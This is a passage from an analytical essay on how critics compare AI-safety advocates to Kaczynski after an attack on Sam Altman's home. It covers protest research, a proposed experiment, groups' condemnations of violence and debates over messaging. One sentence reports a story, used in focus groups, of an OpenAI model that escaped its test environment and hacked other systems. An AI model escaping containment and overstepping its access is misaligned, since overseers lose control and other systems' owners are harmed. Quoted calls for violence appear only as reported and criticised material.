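Other research on extreme protest has found mixed effects. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment and lowered support only for the radicals in the American one. In six earlier experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters while increasing concern about climate change. If the same holds for AI, a critic could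 make advocates look frightening without making the public any less worried about superintelligence.

### An experiment on the comparison itself

Recent research on AI and public opinion has mostly tested the advocates' messages rather than their opponents' labels. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to warnings about AI. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. Engagious found that this story worked with both sexes and both ideologies. This suggests that critics would be attacking advocates before an audience fairly receptive to the advocates' warnings, but it doesn't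 show whether the attack would work.

An experiment could find out. Every participant would read the same description of an invented group that wants a treaty against superintelligence, followed by one of six versions of a critic's article:

1. The critic's arguments alone.
2. The same arguments, calling the group "doomers".
3. The same arguments, comparing the group to a notorious cult leader who had nothing to do with technology.
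4. The same arguments, comparing the group to Kaczynski.
5. The fourth version, followed by a reply in which the group denies being like Kaczynski.
6. The fourth version, followed by a reply in which the group condemns all violence and returns to its proposal without mentioning him.

The researchers would include the cult leader because any nasty comparison may do some damage, and they would want to know what Kaczynski's name adds. Participants would then say whether they support the treaty, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, whether the group would approve of violence, and what they think of the critic. The last question would show whether the comparison puts ordinary readers off the critic, as it put sponsors off Heartland.

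The answers about catastrophe would be the most revealing. Kaczynski's name is no evidence about what a superintelligence would do, so if people who read the fourth version thought catastrophe less likely than people who read the first, the comparison would have persuaded them through a fallacy. If they were only more suspicious that the group condoned violence, they would be mistaken about the group but not about AI. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether people remember the association after they have forgotten the critic's arguments.

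The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

people per version ≈ 16 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 800

or nearly 5,000 people for all six versions. A study with 100 people per version could easily miss an effect of that size.

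## How AI safety advocates have answered in public

Advocates had to respond to the attack on Sam Altman's home within hours. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the police to hold whoever was responsible to account. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety.

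A condemnation is weak evidence of what a group privately thinks, because a group that was secretly pleased by an attack would condemn it too. But silence would have suggested approval, and a young follower who is considering an attack at least learns from the condemnation that the movement will disown him.

Much of the open approval came from people who had no obvious connection to AI safety and probably never saw PauseAI's statement. Transformer, an AI news outlet whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, described in *The AI safety movement needs normies* how Instagram users joked about the firebomb and asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail, many of them under their full names. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz called the Instagram comments the scariest reaction so far, and observed that the site is about as far from AI safety circles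 as one can get.

### How PauseAI and Stop AI dealt with the suspect

PauseAI had more to explain than the Future of Life Institute, because Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect, had been on its Discord forum for two years. PauseAI said he took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. Moderators had warned him over the one message they flagged as ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that Discord banned him too, for "off-platform behavior".

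One of PauseAI's moderators then began deleting his messages, which the group said was its standard process when it bans someone. Colleagues stopped the moderator once they realized that investigators might need the messages. Deleting the posts of a man who has just been arrested for attempted murder looks terrible whatever the reason. PauseAI deserves some credit for disclosing this itself, but it did not say how many messages were deleted or publish the ambiguous one, so outsiders had to rely on its account of what the messages contained.

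Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes one message that did become public, a post from December 3, 2025 linked to Moreno-Gama: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On a campaigners' forum, "act" usually means going to a protest or writing to a senator, though the post sounds sinister now. Banning everyone who wrote such things would soon remove most of a forum's members.

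Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, an article hostile to the advocates, disputes PauseAI's statement that he had no role and says he held six "community roles" within the group. Both accounts may be accurate, because a Discord "role" is a label attached to a user's account. Many forums let members choose their own, so a person can have six without doing any work for the organization. If any of the six came with duties, PauseAI's statement was wrong.

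Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which is a separate organization from the international group. She told Goldman that the forum was distinct from the channels her group uses to organize, and that the suspect "didn't get any further in onboarding". The distinction matters to her, but most newspaper readers will only notice that the two groups have the same name.

Stop AI, a smaller protest group, wrote on X that he had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm "yes", and he never posted there again.

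This was the right answer, and it protected the group. But it also ended the conversation with a young man who had just revealed what was on his mind. An organizer could have asked him why he wanted to know. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama spent two years on PauseAI's forum and, if the charges are true, it didn't restrain him. His case doesn't refute the argument, since people who calm down after joining a campaign don't make the news, but neither group has offered evidence of how many there are.

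### Rules on nonviolence and how the groups enforced them

Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization" in its proposal for a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI. Its members block doors and get arrested. PauseAI rejects even non-violent lawbreaking. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience, and the two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

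In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during an internal dispute. According to RealClearMarkets, *The Atlantic* reported that he had said, "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members went to his home and found it unlocked and empty. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post that reproduces the group's statement, Stop AI then alerted security staff at the major American AI companies and announced publicly that he might be a danger to himself or others. It also asked him to get in touch and told him that, as far as it knew, he could still turn back. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its employees to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026. No court has tested these allegations.

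Stop AI's warning is better evidence of its attitude to violence than anything the groups wrote after the attack on Altman's home. It told the companies it was campaigning against that one of its own founders might be dangerous, an embarrassing admission that a group indifferent to violence would be unlikely to make. But the case also shows that even people who helped write a policy may not follow it. *You can't trust violence*, an advocate's essay published after the attack, called the Stop AI incident surprising because the group had committed itself to nonviolence from the start.

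PauseAI US distanced itself at once, saying it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reported that PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI had named. This doesn't contradict the statement if the protest came before he started the new group, but it shows how small the AI protest movement was.

The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said that the right way to react to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The Center's response was about as strong as an employer's can be. Sherman later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public, once it understood the risk, would reasonably want to shut AI down. For critics looking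 for an advocate who called for private violence, his remark is a better quotation than the airstrike passage, because he was talking about what ordinary people should do.

The Dossier wrote that the groups' statements "don't close the logical trap these movements have set for themselves". This is a fair description of the statements, because "We condemn all violence" gives no reason why someone certain of extinction should refrain from it. Advocates have given their reasons in longer essays such as *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, but someone who reads only the press releases could easily think they have none. A press office could fix this by adding two sentences on why an attack would be wrong and useless.

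The Dossier's demand is still hard for any advocate to meet. If condemnations, expulsions and arguments don't count, advocates can only stop saying that AI may kill everyone, even though they think it may.

### Shapira's debate with Balik

After the attack, Liron Shapira, the podcast host and PauseAI volunteer, invited anyone on Twitter who traced it to Yudkowsky's *Time* article to come on his show and argue with him. Steven Balik, a data engineer and activist short seller (an investor who bets publicly that share prices will fall), accepted. *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence”?* (Shapira, 2026), the resulting 52-minute episode, came out on April 16. Balik had used the word "esoterrorism" in the title of an essay in October 2025, six months before the firebomb attack.

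Shapira began with the article, saying that Yudkowsky was talking about a treaty and that any treaty raises the question of what to do when somebody breaks it. He thought the answer had to include heavy sanctions and potentially force. He said he had been baffled in 2023 when Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement had become violent.

Balik's opening statement was mostly about how people in AI talk to the public, not about airstrikes. He thought that the language models behind products like ChatGPT had been "pushed to their limit" and that the companies had stopped explaining what the models were good for. He said that people at the labs and at Yudkowsky's institute talked about the singularity in a quasi-religious way while enormous sums went into projects the public didn't understand, which left people confused, excluded and scared. He wanted the labs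 to give up "magical thinking" in their public messages and talk about practical benefits. He called the *Time* article "just one piece" of the problem.

Besides disagreeing with Shapira about how to read one sentence, Balik was complaining about a mood, for which he held OpenAI as responsible as Yudkowsky. Shapira was defending a proposal, and he would not have answered this complaint even by proving that the article only described the enforcement of a treaty.

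Each of them conceded something. Shapira granted that the man accused of the attack supported PauseAI's mission, which PauseAI did not say in its statement. He also accepted that Yudkowsky's treaty would be enforced by airstrikes if necessary. He spent about a quarter of the episode on an "ideological Turing test", in which a debater tries to describe the opponent's view well enough that the opponent accepts the description. According to the chapter title, he passed.

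Balik retreated further from the literal accusation. When the discussion reached the word "esoterrorist", Shapira reminded him that they had been treating the article as "a minor agitation". Balik didn't dispute this, and justified the label only by the article's mention of airstrikes, a standard that would also make most defense ministers terrorists. When Shapira protested that they were escalating, Balik replied that it was great "because it's all nonsense".

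The full episode makes clear that the man who called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air. But Balik had 33,000 followers on Twitter, and those who saw only the word there wouldn't have known that. Shapira also argued that the label is itself incendiary, which is a good point to make to somebody who blames violence on heated language.

### The charge of a double standard

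Advocates also reply that the heads of the AI companies have issued the same warnings and nobody calls them terrorists. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported that Altman had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Jordyn Abrams cited Altman's Senate testimony that the technology could "go quite wrong", Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and an Anthropic post that called for slowing AI development globally so that humans would not lose control. PauseAI also pointed out in its statement on the attack that many of the people building these systems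 share its concern.

Whether this is a double standard depends on the accusation. If critics say that fearing extinction by AI makes someone comparable to Kaczynski, then the same applies to the executives who signed the statement, and it is inconsistent to leave them out.

A critic who objects to airstrikes can fairly treat Altman differently from Yudkowsky, because Altman has never proposed any. That difference doesn't justify extending the accusation to every campaigner, including those who have never mentioned airstrikes.

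The consistency argument is also awkward for AI executives who say they fear extinction. If sincere fear calls for desperate measures, they should at least stop building AI. Executives usually answer that having a careful company at the front is safer than leaving the field to careless ones. Right or wrong, this is a judgment about what would work, and critics who accept it from an executive should also be willing to listen when a campaigner says that laws would work and bombs would not.

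Several critics have been quite even-handed in claiming that warnings lead to attacks. Abrams directed her appeal to the industry's leaders, and in 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt was blaming Altman for doomsday talk. When executives warn of catastrophe, people tend to accuse them of cynicism rather than extremism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it.

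The charge therefore holds against only some critics. Even where it holds, it shows only that the critic has been unfair, since Altman and Yudkowsky could both have been reckless. It also has a drawback that advocates seldom mention. When they quote Altman on extinction, they make the fear sound respectable, but they also tell an angry listener that Altman knows he may be risking the listener's life and is carrying on regardless.

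### How plainly to speak

Abrams asked for a public conversation about AI "based on facts and not fear". Many advocates would agree that it should be based on facts, but they think the facts are frightening. They have been arguing among themselves about what to do.

The January 2025 version of PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells volunteers to inspire hope, because people who feel dread tend to do nothing, and to emphasize that smarter-than-human AI is not inevitable and that countries have successfully banned technologies before. This is sensible, particularly if despair about lawful remedies makes violence more likely. The guidance also tells volunteers to make people feel responsible, since "there are no adults in the room right now" and "You need to be the one to do this". Nearly everyone will take that as a reason to write to a politician, but volunteers shouldn't say it to someone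 in a crisis without the message of hope.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on an advocates' forum, makes a more ambitious case for restraint. It argues that people who expect others to be their enemies stop looking for deals that would benefit both, so talk of enmity leads to conflict, and conflict over AI could lead to catastrophe. The essay grades such talk by intensity. Telling one uninvolved colleague that two leaders hate each other does little harm, while announcing in a high-profile post that one leader wants to destroy another does much more, even if the speaker sincerely believes it. The essay's public example is a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

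One reader objected that enmity can be one-sided. If AI companies already treat governments as obstacles, a government that doesn't notice is worse off, and warning it may help. Another thought such tact distorts the truth in ways that matter. For example, many plans for governing AI assume that rival companies will cooperate, and the people who write those plans need to know if Altman and Amodei can't stand each other. A third argued that if advocates won't call those endangering everyone enemies, people won't believe them when they say how worried they are. Critics already cite advocates' mildness as evidence that they don't mean what they say.

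The most useful suggestion in the discussion was to condemn people's actions without labeling the people themselves. One reader had written that those who insist on building superintelligence "absolutely are enemies". Another replied that a researcher called a murderer may stop caring whether he behaves well, and that other people may give up trying to talk to him. Someone proposed "mass manslaughterer" as a more accurate term. The distinction between condemning actions and labeling people also matters for the comparison with Kaczynski. Most people believe that force against murderers is sometimes justified, so calling researchers murderers supplies part of the argument for violence that advocates reject. One reader thought that AI researchers were already put off by people who call them evil and who "are probably not averse to killing them".

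Harsh language and a willingness to break the law don't always go together. Elmore threw out two members over civil disobedience, but in Shapira's June 2026 episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she argued for publicly shaming people who take jobs at those companies. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, which Shapira recorded with her that autumn, she argued for jailing AI developers. Jail is lawful force, so none of this contradicts her rejection of violence. Even Weiss-Blatt, who told Goldman that Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom", added that Elmore never advocates violence. In the later episode, Elmore also accused Yudkowsky of damaging the cause's reputation, though she objected more to his public behavior than to his warnings. Shapira thought she was asking too much of the man who had laid the movement's foundations.

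Softening the message may not win over the most hostile critics. The campaign that Guillaume Verdon called "evil" was a free one-month residency for people who make videos, and it already had a submissive name, PLZDONTKILLUS. Clarke would himself side with the accelerationists, but he expected a casual observer to sympathize with the campaigners. Advocates who moderate their tone are more likely to impress that observer than to impress Verdon.

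Others want advocates to change what they campaign on as well as their tone. Transformer argued that they should build a broad movement around what already worries people, such as jobs, children and data centers, and so give angry people a political outlet. It noted that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that such a broad movement would end up dropping the issue of extinction, and that a badly run one could squander the experts' credibility. A broad movement would look less like a sect, which should make the Unabomber comparison harder to sustain. But it would also include more of the people who went on Instagram to cheer the attack, and its organizers would have to answer for them.

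Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks her colleagues are too nervous about involving the public. Some of them, she writes, treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". She thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous, and that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much.

The economics writer Noah Smith told Shapira that he and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in Washington because they talked to policymakers as if they were arguing on LessWrong. By the autumn of 2026, Elmore was reporting more success. Her volunteers visited congressional offices about four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and she said the offices suddenly wanted details. Shapira recalled a senior congressional aide who had refused to discuss a treaty, and said that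 a couple of weeks later, after Coxon's resignation, the questions were about how much money to give the government's AI safety institute. These are anecdotes from advocates, who credit the change to an insider's resignation rather than to a better choice of words. Shapira thought personal attacks on advocates were continuing but losing their force, now that dozens of members of Congress were saying similar things.
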